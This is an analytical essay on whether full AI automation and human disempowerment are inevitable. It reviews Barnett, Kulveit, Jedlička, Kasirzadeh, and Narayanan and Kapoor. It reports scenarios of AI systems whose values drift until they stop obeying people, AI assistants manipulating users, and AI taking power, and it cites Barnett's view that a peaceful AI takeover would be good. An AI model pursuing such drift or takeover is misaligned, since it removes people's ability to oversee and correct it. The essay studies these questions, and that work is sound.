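Barnett and colleagues address two obvious objections to their essay, that Americans nearly stopped building nuclear power plants and that no country clones people. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and other sources did the same job at a similar cost. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They think cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one human generation.

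The essay then lists restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. The essay concludes that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

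In each of these cases, a government was trying to stop a working technology from spreading. A decision not to develop a technology is easier to enforce in one respect, because there is no finished design to smuggle. Some efforts to stop a technology from spreading have also worked for a very long time. China kept the secret of silk production from the West for centuries, apparently by threatening to execute anyone who revealed it, even though silk was very lucrative.

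Drago points out that the essay has narrowed its claim by this stage. It first claims that inventions emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later that only technologies with a decisive advantage are inevitable. He argues that even this narrower thesis cannot be falsified if its defenders judge a technology's importance by what happened to it. If people give up a technology, or deliberate effort produces one early, the defenders can say that it was never decisive.

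The charge is fair if the defenders judge importance this way, but they don't have to. A historian could find out how much people at the time expected to gain from a technology, and how soon, and then look for cases in which they expected a large, early gain and held back anyway. A clear case would count against the thesis.

Drago's main example of successful steering is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported solar and wind power, largely because of climate change, long before either could compete with fossil fuels. Costs fell as production grew, and renewables became competitive. Barnett and colleagues could answer that this confirms their point about substitutes, since people moved away from coal when something else worked about as well. But the substitute was good enough only because people had decided years earlier to pay for its development. The example suggests that people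 have a limited kind of control: they can avoid a harmful technology by making an alternative competitive in time.

### Replacing workers or assisting them

Barnett and colleagues' argument about AI starts from the claim that a machine could in principle perform any task. They expect AI to raise productivity almost everywhere, so they think a country that refused it would quickly fall far behind. They think AI will mostly assist workers in the short run, because its abilities are limited, but they expect that in the long run systems that replace workers will outcompete those that assist them.

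Their example is cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm helps a human cleaner, but the cleaner still has to be in the room. A humanoid robot that does the whole job removes this limit, and a manufacturer could build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once.

This argument explains well why a buyer might prefer the robot if it works and costs less than the cleaner. It does not show that such robots will be built, since what a machine could do in principle may be very far from what anyone can build. It also does not show that every government would permit them. The essay relies on competition between firms and between countries to overcome any reluctance.

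Drago accepts that competition is powerful and looks for ways to make AI tools that help workers competitive. Very few people can advance the most capable AI, which is why Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and then, reportedly, half a billion more. He thinks a few hundred of them might change the direction of the field if they chose to work on these tools. He also expects demand for the tools to grow as automation spreads, because people will pay to stay employed. More customers would mean faster feedback and lower costs, as happened with solar power.

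His own list of projects includes AI models that have detailed information about one person and act only for that person, cheap models that small businesses can run on their own equipment, and very capable systems limited to a narrow field. The last would follow the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

Drago admits that he can't guarantee success. He also sees that much depends on timing, because people who have lost their wages can't buy many tools, so the market he is counting on would shrink as automation advanced. His reply is strongest on the near future. He thinks assistance could stay competitive for a long time and perhaps forever, but he offers much less support for "forever", so most of his reply doesn't undermine the essay's long-run claim. If the long run is a century away, though, that claim has little bearing on what an engineer should do today.

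### What Barnett has said at different times

The founders of Mechanize agree with much of the structural AI risk argument about labor. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett estimated about a one in three chance that human wages will crash below subsistence level, the minimum a person needs to stay alive, within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. Barnett reasoned that investment can supply more and more AI workers but not more land, so each additional worker eventually adds less. The founders disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about what happens next. The founders expect most people to prosper on income from investments, government and charity, and note that rich countries already redistribute income on a large scale. But Barnett had also warned that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

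In May 2023, two years before he co-founded Mechanize, Barnett described in an online comment the way he thought AI was most likely to lead to disaster. AI would improve gradually, and within one to ten years AI and robots would go from producing 10% of economic output to nearly all of it. People would retire and hand over real power while keeping their titles. The AI systems would serve them at first, but the systems' values would drift until they stopped listening to people. Barnett thought this was somewhat likely and would be "very bad".

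His main reason for putting the scenario's probability at no more than 50% was that it involved no major deception, so people could use AI to predict the outcome and advise them on preventing it. He noted that this could fail if there were no remedy, if people needed superintelligence to find one, if they ignored the advice, or if they couldn't coordinate well enough to follow it.

The 2025 essay contains nothing like this. Kulveit took the contrast as a sign that Barnett had forgotten his own argument against inevitability. But in the 2023 comment, Barnett offered hope of avoiding the harm and treated automation itself almost as a given. In another comment that year, he predicted that competitive pressure would force people to automate nearly every job, that wages would fall almost to zero, and that a large welfare state would leave the vast majority better off than in 2023. His views on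 whether automation will happen seem to have changed little. The 2025 essay omits the possibility that automation goes badly and that people might act in time.

Barnett replied that his views had changed on various questions, but that his critics were inferring larger changes than the comment warranted. He quoted another 2023 comment, in which he had said that a peaceful AI takeover, with AI systems gaining legal rights and being hired to run society, would be good. He still considered the May scenario his best guess at how things could go wrong, but said he had chosen his words poorly and should have distinguished two kinds of disempowerment. He objects to AI systems seizing power by force, but thinks it would probably be good, or at least neutral, if people willingly transferred power through law and trade.

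The older comment supports his claim that he has been consistent. His distinction also shows how far his view is from that of Kulveit and colleagues, who are most worried about transfers of power that look voluntary at every step. When another participant asked about people who lawfully lose the means to support themselves, Barnett agreed that mass destitution would be bad. He thought it unlikely, because automation would create so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy. The argument about implicit alignment directly challenges this answer, since a society's ability to provide for people does not give its institutions a reason to do so.

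### Delay, redirection and permanent refusal

Testing the inevitability thesis against history requires distinguishing delay, redirection and permanent refusal. Delay means people develop or adopt a technology later than they could have, redirection means they put their effort into a different technology or method, and permanent refusal means they never use the technology. Only permanent refusal contradicts the essay's claim that a technology eventually arrives, as water always reaches the valley floor. Nobody can observe permanent refusal, because a historian can only report that people have refused so far.

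Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. States considered or began roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs, and most ended without a weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological "death dust". Such cases are easy to overlook because unbuilt weapons leave little trace, and because people may assume in hindsight that they would never have worked.

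Researchers at AI Impacts use a stricter standard in their *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes three of these cases, which Jeffrey Heninger studied in detail.

Geoengineering would cool the planet by, for example, spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. It could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Safety rules have raised the cost of building nuclear power plants in the United States about tenfold. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward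 by more than a month, but the first such trial for COVID-19 took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that doing without these trials during the pandemic led to the loss of trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of lives or more.

Regulators have a reason to be this cautious, since people blame them if they approve something harmful but rarely if they block something useful. Limits on using a technology also slow its improvement. Companies that built few nuclear plants had little chance to learn how to build them cheaply, so the plants stayed expensive.

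The sums are very large, but it isn't clear that anyone in particular turned them down. Cleaner air benefits everyone, but a power company can't charge for it. A vaccine maker might have sold no more doses by finishing a month earlier. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily. The three cases therefore show that societies can give up enormous benefits, but not that anyone resists the quick, overwhelming advantage to the adopter that the Mechanize essay specifies.

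Nuclear weapons come closer to that test. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) counts about ten countries that have them, far fewer than could build them, and judges that only the United States and France developed them independently. The most powerful bomb ever tested exploded in 1961. States have reduced their stockpiles since the Cold War, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Barnett and colleagues are right that humanity did not forgo the technology, but if overwhelming military advantage left states no choice, many more of them would have the bomb.

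The various cases support different conclusions about what people can control:

| Technology | What people did | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | Governments and investors paid for it before it could compete | Redirection |
| Nuclear power in the US | Regulators made new plants uneconomic, and utilities used other fuels | Redirection, and delay in reactor design |
| Human challenge trials | Ethics boards rarely allowed them, so researchers used slower trials | Redirection, at the price of delay |
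| Geoengineering | Scientists and activists blocked experiments | Delay so far |
| Human cloning | Governments and scientists have refused for about a generation | Delay, and possibly refusal |
| Nuclear weapons | Most capable states went without, but some did not | Refusal by single states |
| Biological weapons | States signed a ban, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it | Refusal by some states, and the difficulty of checking it |

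Cloning looks most like permanent refusal, but the essay's point that its benefits come slowly has some force, because a clone takes about twenty years to grow up. One online critic replied that copies of the greatest mathematicians would be an immense advantage, and that delaying superintelligence by even one generation could be very useful. Both replies are reasonable, but cloning is still not a close match for software that a company can use the day it is finished.

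All these lists are also biased, because the researchers set out to find cases of restraint. AI Impacts acknowledges that people do not ban most technologies. The examples can refute the claim that restraint is impossible, but they cannot show how likely it is in a new case.

AI differs from the other technologies in ways that make it harder to restrain in some respects and easier in others. Developers can work remotely and copy a finished system easily, and an inspector may struggle to tell a data center that is training a dangerous model from one that is updating a search engine. But the most capable models need a lot of specialized hardware, and at several stages of the supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. Partial success may also be worth less with AI, because a single system might endanger everyone, whereas a country that builds half as many nuclear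 plants has roughly halved the waste.

The length of a pause also matters. Most of AI Impacts' historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. Barnett himself argued in 2023 that steadily tightening regulation might hold back AI research for that long under existing institutions. He thought a pause of 1,000 years would take something more drastic, and an indefinite one would probably require a worldwide police state. AI Impacts doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation, because each generation would have to be persuaded to keep it. If full automation is inevitable, a 50-year pause would only delay it, but the delay would be longer than most people's working lives.

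The same distinctions apply to what AI companies and governments do. A company that pauses its training for a few weeks shows that it can delay, but it has redirected its work only if it then builds something different. A single company also cannot refuse on behalf of its rivals. If it abandons a promise to pause because competitors are catching up, that is evidence of the pressure the essay describes. A government's decision not to slow AI down makes restraint less likely, but it is still a choice and cannot show that the government had no alternative.

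Beliefs about inevitability influence these choices too. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the scholars Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief "has real consequences". An engineer convinced that automation will come regardless has one less reason to turn down a job at Mechanize.

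Delay can matter even to someone who thinks full automation is inevitable. *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist's reply to the Mechanize essay, argues this using the end of the British Empire as an example. It holds that the American colonies, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent eventually, but Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The reply also holds that governments treat citizens well largely because they need their work, which is close to the outcome thesis and is its reason for worrying about AI. It argues that faster automation leaves society less time to adapt and prepare.

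Barnett thinks speed is worth the risk. He estimates that faster progress in medicine could save billions of lives, and he doubts that a pause would do much to reduce the chance of AI systems taking power by force. He may be right about the pause, but his argument leaves out the gradual loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Extra time to write protections into law could help much more against that loss.

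## The view that gradual disempowerment scenarios are determinist

Kulveit accused the founders of Mechanize of technological determinism in October 2025. Ten months later, Jedlička (2026) made the same charge against him. *Why do we need social singularity* argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment "remain essentially technologically deterministic" because they describe what AI would do to people but include little about how people would react. He works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences and draws mainly on sociology and the history of technology.

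Jedlička's accusation of determinism is harder to prove than Kulveit's accusation against Barnett and colleagues, who openly claim that nobody can prevent full automation. Kulveit and colleagues deny this and propose countermeasures, so Jedlička has to infer their determinism from what they leave out.

### Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harm

Besides the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, Jedlička examines one that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh published in 2025. Most earlier writers on AI catastrophe had imagined a single abrupt event. Kasirzadeh describes how less severe harms could add up to a catastrophe. In Jedlička's summary, they are of five kinds:

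- AI assistants manipulate the people who use them.
- Cyberattacks, biological threats and unreliable information make societies less secure.
- Surveillance spreads and trust declines.
- The economy becomes unstable.
- People's rights suffer.

A society might survive any one of these. Kasirzadeh thinks together they could wear down its ability to recover, until a chain of events causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to the frog that stays in slowly heating water because it never notices the change.

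Kasirzadeh's scenario does not need the capability premise, because people can use AI to spy on citizens or attack a hospital's computers long before AI can do nearly all human work. A reader who doubts that AI will ever replace most workers therefore has a reason to set aside much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but not hers. Her scenario also ends with institutions breaking down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues imagine institutions that may go on working efficiently while no longer serving people.

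Jedlička also finds cruder examples of this approach. Ishizaki and Sugiyama, for instance, model AI systems that keep improving themselves, and state that their model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička considers this assumption highly unrealistic. The assumption is harmless if readers treat the result as conditional on it, but it prevents the model from showing how likely the process is in a world with strikes, elections and wars.

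### Determinism as a method

Jedlička describes both a strong version of technological determinism and a weak one, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum matters more. He also uses the term for a method of constructing scenarios that gives priority to technical momentum. A forecaster can use this method without believing either the inevitability thesis or the outcome thesis. For example, a forecaster might extend the trend in AI capabilities to 2040 and ask what such AI would do to employment, but forget to ask whether angry voters would have changed the trend by 2035.

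Methodological determinism is easier to demonstrate than a belief in determinism, but it is a less serious flaw. If Jedlička is right, Kulveit and colleagues have made their scenario look smoother and more likely than it is, without contradicting their claim that people can prevent it.

He quotes their phrase "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives" as evidence that they extrapolate. He also complains that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, portray a passive public, and assume AI will spread in roughly the same way everywhere. He thinks they portray the public as passive partly because of the theory they use, which treats the economy, politics and other parts of society as systems that affect one another. The sociologist C. Wright Mills criticized theories of this kind in 1959 for neglecting conflict and people's ability to act.

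In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain more broadly that writers who predict AGI will completely transform society treat it less as a technology than as a kind of alchemy that dissolves human institutions. This describes Kulveit and colleagues poorly, since they explain at length what ties present-day institutions to people. But it overlaps with the complaint about determinism, because explaining how an institution works now is different from explaining how its members would defend it.

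Jedlička's complaint that both scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback is partly fair. In reinforcing feedback, a change leads to more of the same, as when AI profits pay for lobbying that increases them. In balancing feedback, a change provokes a response that limits it, as when layoffs anger voters, who then elect a government that taxes automation. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would coordinate to stop the process, and countermeasures they propose, such as regulation and taxes, would be balancing feedback. But they present these as remedies that people ought to adopt, and say much less about what people would do unprompted as the scenario unfolded. The complaint therefore applies better to their scenario than to their paper as a whole.

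If technological upheaval normally provokes protest and new laws, these responses are part of what happens "by default", and a scenario without them describes an unusually docile society. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that their scenario doesn't require docility, because people would resist but fail. Their argument would then depend on a claim about how much power people have once institutions need them less.

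### Resistance while people still have leverage

Jedlička argues that disruptive technology has repeatedly led people to organize against it. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines during the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. He finds early signs of the same response to AI. Activists have gone on hunger strike, saboteurs have tried to corrupt companies' training data, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. He thinks resistance could grow because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier victims of automation, and because ideas can spread quickly even when the grievances behind them grow slowly.

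Jedlička imagines two opposing blocs forming. People who work for AI companies and their suppliers would have reasons to defend the industry, and might join its owners as "AI-loyalists". People who had lost jobs or independence might become "anti-AI radicals". Each bloc would organize partly in response to the other, a process sociologists call countermobilization.

People might also differ in how they respond psychologically to AI. According to reactance theory, people who feel that a freedom they value is threatened become motivated to restore it. An AI system that supervised someone's work or tried to manage their life might therefore provoke defiance. But people also become attached to machines. Jedlička describes an experiment in which Nozawa and colleagues put robots in family homes for children to touch and hold. The children formed strong bonds with the robots within days, even though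 the robots could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Jedlička expects talking robots to seem even more like family members. Such attachment would make resistance less likely, so the psychological evidence gives some support both to Jedlička's prediction of a backlash and to Kulveit's worries about culture.

The historical cases are limited evidence because nineteenth-century mill owners and farmers still needed many workers, and Hollywood studios in 2023 still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when that need ends, which no past revolt can show directly. Jedlička objects that they mention revolution only in passing and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. They could say more, but their assumption is a reason to expect resistance to fail, and he doesn't show that it is false. He also concedes that the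 direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing rioters were often short-lived.

His complaint about a passive public is more convincing for the years before institutions stop needing people. Displacement would take time, and workers who saw it coming could use their leverage while they still had it. They might win laws that slow their replacement or reserve certain roles for people. If so, AI that can replace workers need not replace them, which counts against the inevitability thesis. The complaint counts less against the outcome thesis, because people would have lost much of that leverage after displacement.

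Resistance could also make things worse. Jedlička notes that a government's suppression of an uprising may strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He accepts that some paths may lead to disempowerment much like the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe, and he thinks society might follow their scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it without warning. He therefore disagrees with them about how likely and how smooth the process is. He does not estimate its probability, and he admits having no systematic procedure for turning his mechanisms into scenarios.

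### Countries that take different paths

Kulveit and colleagues warn of disempowerment that is "global and permanent". Jedlička doubts that it would be global, because countries have different laws, customs and political systems. He thinks the European Union's regulation, workers' rights and social security may help it absorb job losses. China's Communist Party can closely control how companies develop and use AI, while the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. He therefore expects AI to reach different societies at different speeds and with different effects.

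This complaint targets the outcome thesis and resembles MacKenzie and Wajcman's reply about the stirrup. If the same technology has different effects in different societies, the technology alone doesn't determine the effects. But not all of Jedlička's examples show that people would keep their influence. Tight party control over AI would not necessarily give Chinese citizens more power, and a party with obedient AI might need them less. Several countries could develop differently and still end up with governments that no longer depend on their people. The European example is better evidence against the outcome thesis, provided that European protections could survive competition from countries without them. Kulveit and colleagues would question whether they could, because they expect competition to put anyone who holds back at a disadvantage.

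Jedlička also emphasizes path dependence, the way earlier decisions limit later ones. British companies had built railways with different gauges, or distances between the rails, and Parliament settled the dispute with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Once a railway has laid thousands of miles of track, changing the gauge is very expensive. Jedlička thinks early choices about AI could last in the same way. Developers now decide whether to release their models for anyone to copy or keep them private, and what instructions their systems should obey. Later systems may inherit these choices.

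Path dependence suggests that more than one future is possible, which again counts against the outcome thesis. But it also supports the second half of the warning, because a society that is organized around AI labor may find it hard to change back. Kulveit and colleagues similarly think people have a choice now but may eventually lose it. If both sides are right about lock-in, early laws on AI matter more than later ones, and a country that waits to see whether its citizens lose influence may act too late.

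### Forecasts that change what they predict

A sound bank can fail if enough of its customers believe a rumor that it is in trouble and withdraw their money. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jedlička uses this idea to argue that people respond to their interpretation of AI as well as to AI itself, and that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh leave interpretation out of their scenarios.

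Karl Marx's prediction of a conflict between workers and capitalists had more complicated effects. Movements that believed him set out to win the conflict, and his opponents organized against them, partly in response to the same prediction. Jedlička thinks that once organized groups adopt a diagnosis of society, they change the society it describes, though he does not claim that a theory alone caused the conflicts of the twentieth century.

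A forecast can also be self-defeating. Suppose an expert tells a government that there is an 80% chance of mass unemployment, and the government takes measures that reduce the chance to 30%. Her forecast is now wrong because the government believed it. If she had said 30%, the government might have relaxed, and the chance might have risen to 60%. To be accurate, she would need a number that stayed correct after people reacted to it, perhaps 50%. She could avoid this problem by saying that there is an 80% chance of mass unemployment unless the government acts, because that conditional claim can stay true whatever the government does.

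This problem arises only for people who think the outcome can be changed, since otherwise an announcement would make no difference. Kulveit and colleagues think it can, and they want their forecast to prompt people to prevent it from coming true. Their scenario doesn't include the effects of their warning, but it is a little odd to accuse people who publish a warning of forgetting that warnings can have effects. Their position does make the forecast hard to judge if people never lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues could say that the world listened to them, while a critic could say that there was never any danger. To settle the matter, a historian would have to find out what people did, and whether the pressure to replace them would otherwise have been strong enough to end their influence.

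Writers on AI often discuss a technological singularity, the point at which AI reaches human level or begins to improve explosively, and they usually expect society to change dramatically as a result. Jedlička's main proposal, which builds on the idea that forecasts have effects, is that the social change could come first. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is near. To qualify, the response would have to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests and regulatory delays would not count.

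In one version, frightened societies restrict AI so severely that the technological singularity never happens. In another, people ignore the warnings and it happens anyway. Expectations could also hasten the singularity. If companies expect their rivals to automate, they may invest in automation they would otherwise have postponed, so the prediction of full automation would help bring it about.

The social singularity is Jedlička's most direct challenge to the inevitability thesis, because in some versions the technology never arrives. The concept would be more useful if he specified how large a response must be to count as one. Many governments and companies already change their plans because of what they expect AI to do, and without a clearer threshold, two observers could disagree about whether the same laws and protests showed that a social singularity had begun.

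### "AI as Normal Technology"

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also reject technological determinism, but expect a much calmer future than Jedlička does. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should remain in control of AI and that institutions will help determine what it does, not that AI is unimportant. They predict that its largest economic and social effects will take decades.

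The journalist Derek Thompson, summarizing their view in May 2026, notes that new technologies also normally lead to financial bubbles, winner-take-all markets and powerful monopolies. So even if AI is normal in their sense, its benefits and the power it brings could still go to very few people.

In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they reject determinism because a technology's social effects come from complex interactions between technology and people, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. AI companions and the delusions that some users develop surprised most observers, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived when they wrote. They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026. They found his technical predictions remarkably accurate, but his predictions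 about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. One forecaster's record is limited evidence, but it is what one would expect if the outcome thesis were false.

Narayanan and Kapoor think several obstacles stand between a new capability and its effects on society. In a talk for the World Bank with the same title as their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from capability to effects into four stages. The first two are part of development, and the last two are part of diffusion, the process by which people and organizations adopt a technology.

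| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

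Better AI would not remove obstacles to adoption that lie outside the AI system. Factories, for example, had to reorganize work before they gained much from electricity. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because developers could improve them only by testing them on roads, so slow adoption also slowed invention. Narayanan and Kapoor add that American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

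### Which part of the argument they dispute

A critic of a structural AI risk argument could deny that AI will become able to do nearly all human work, or deny that the later steps follow. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the step from capability to displacement. In their guide, they write that effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and that neither a disappointing new model nor a technical breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

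Narayanan's example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says the projected growth doesn't seem to be due to any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If he is right, even AI that can do every task in a job might not replace the person who does it.

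Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and think there are few real-world tasks at which AI could far surpass people as it does at chess. But the capability premise doesn't require superintelligence. A company would have reason to replace its accountants with AI that was equally good and cost less.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan described a future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. The post argues that such AI would seem to think much as people do, which makes it hard to call normal technology. Narayanan would probably answer that an executive who consults AI remains in charge. But if the AI's advice is nearly always better, nobody needs the executive's judgment, so the executive's authority depends on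 rules about who may decide.

Narayanan predicts that most human tasks will involve specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He points out that the Industrial Revolution also changed almost completely what people counted as work. If most people had jobs supervising AI, companies and governments would still depend on them, and implicit alignment might survive. But most human tasks could be supervisory even if few people were needed to do them. A company that once employed a thousand people might need only ten supervisors.

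They also hold that AI should remain under human control, and the guide calls their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". If supervisors keep their jobs because AI cannot do them, the capability premise is false. But the premise may still be true if supervisors keep their jobs because the law requires a human in charge. Kulveit and colleagues could welcome such a law without changing their argument, because that argument is about what happens "by default", without countermeasures of this kind.

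Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts also cover a limited period. They do not claim that AI progress will stop once the world they describe has arrived, but they say they do not know what comes next, and they compare the question to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Kulveit and colleagues could therefore be right about a world in which AI can do nearly all human work, even if nothing like it appears in that period. The two pairs of claims conflict only if that world arrives within the next few decades.

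The speed limits offer less protection against Kasirzadeh's scenario. In a May 2026 reply to Thompson in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, but their argument about misuse does not. An attacker can use a new capability without waiting for an organization to adopt it. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the capability and how well society can withstand attacks. Thompson agreed with them about the labor market but was more worried about the risks, and thought those risks might justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning many defenses spread across society, because restrictions on AI companies would depend on a single chokepoint and rivals could soon get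 around them.

### Slow change can still be unprecedented

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's effects could be unlike those of any earlier technology even if they take decades. The blogger accepts much of what they say about slow institutions, but argues that it describes the institutions and not the technology they are adopting. Electricity took decades to transform factories, and people still had to decide what the factories should make. AI could eventually do that thinking too, so people might end up in a different position even if AI also spreads slowly.

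The main example oliviahelens gives is chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted teams of people and computers, and argued for years that such teams could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to oliviahelens, the human partner stopped being useful around 2013. If supervising AI resembles playing on such a team, the jobs that Narayanan expects people to keep might be temporary.

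Narayanan answers that most tasks are not like chess. One difference is that the rules of chess define what counts as winning, while someone has to decide what a hospital or a government should try to achieve. People may keep that role longer than any technical one. But people who tell a machine what they want are often customers, who pay for the service instead of being paid. People's preferences alone would not give an institution a reason to employ them unless it needed them to work out or check its goals.

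The reply also questions Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. oliviahelens cites evidence that language models already forecast better than the typical member of the public, though about 20% worse than the best human forecasters, and that GPT-4 won most one-on-one debates when it had personal information about its opponents. Neither result refutes the predictions, since the best human forecasters were still ahead and winning a debate does not require persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If both predictions failed, the case for some lasting human advantages would be weaker, but the argument about slow organizations would remain.

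Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and they say in their guide that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Self-improvement would speed up capability development, but the obstacles to adoption would remain for at least some time. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a sudden leap in capabilities, because a process lasting thirty years would still be gradual disempowerment.

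A slow transformation could make that process easier or harder to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor think the long path from capability to social effects gives people many opportunities to intervene, and a country with thirty years to act could try several policies and keep those that worked. Kasirzadeh's frog analogy suggests that people may not use the time. Ten million layoffs in one year would probably cause mass protests, but the same losses over thirty years might happen mostly through retirements and jobs that employers never advertised. The backlash Jedlička expects is therefore less certain on the slow timetable that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most likely.

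## Whether a near-certain premise makes a conditional argument determinist

Confidence measures how strongly someone expects an event, whereas determinism is a claim about whether anyone could prevent it. An astronomer might be 95% sure both that a comet will return next spring and that her neighbor will walk his dog tomorrow, even though the neighbor could decide not to go and nobody could stop the comet. Kulveit seems very confident that AI will become able to do nearly all human work. A reader who shares his confidence may feel that his argument leaves people nothing to decide, but being confident that AI will gain this ability does not imply that nobody could prevent it.

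### From "will" to "must"

Let A stand for the capability premise and C for people losing their influence. Suppose the link between them is as tight as it could be, so that C follows from A by logic alone. Structural AI risk arguments don't claim this much, because the link depends on how firms and governments behave. Even so, the truth of A would make C true without making it necessary:

| Premises | Conclusion | Valid? |
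|---|---|---|
| Necessarily, if A then C; and A is true | C is true | Yes |
| Necessarily, if A then C; and A is true | C is necessarily true | No |
| Necessarily, if A then C; and A is necessarily true | C is necessarily true | Yes |

The invalid inference is sometimes called the fatalist fallacy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* illustrates it with the weather. Necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. If it is true, then it will rain, but that doesn't make the rain necessary. Someone who is 95% sure of A has even less basis for inferring necessity, since they aren't certain that A is true.

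The same entry warns that people naturally confuse "it will be" with "it must be". Cicero tried to separate the two in *On Fate* (available on the Logic Museum website). He wrote that if "Cato will come into the Senate" is true, it is as unalterable as "Cato has come". Yet the causes that bring Cato there are matters of chance, and nothing in the order of the universe compels him to go.

Someone who gives A a 95% chance, and C a 90% chance if A happens, must give C a chance of at least 85.5%. They are also making a gloomy forecast, so they can't fairly call their view "only a conditional". But they may still think that people could prove the forecast wrong.

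### What a determinist has to add

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen proposed a rule for passing from one thing nobody can help to another. He was writing about free will, in a book published in 1983. In his usage, no one has a choice about a statement if it is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. His rule, known as Beta, is:

1. No one has a choice about whether p.
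2. No one has a choice about whether, if p, then q.
3. Therefore, no one has a choice about whether q.

For example, no one has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether an exploding sun would end all life on Earth. So if the sun explodes, no one has a choice about whether life ends.

To apply the rule to AI, a determinist would have to defend two premises. The first, which is close to the inevitability thesis, is that no one has a choice about whether AI becomes able to do nearly all human work. The second, which is close to the outcome thesis, is that no one has a choice about whether people lose their influence if it does. Neither premise is about probability, so an author who gives A a 95% chance has not asserted either one. An author who denies either premise can resist the conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues deny the second when they propose democratic reforms that could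 protect people after AI has replaced them.

Van Inwagen wanted to show that nobody has free will if the laws of nature and the distant past fix everything that happens. The debate about AI doesn't depend on whether he was right. If the laws and the past did fix everything, they would fix election results as well as the spread of AI, which would give no reason to single out technology.

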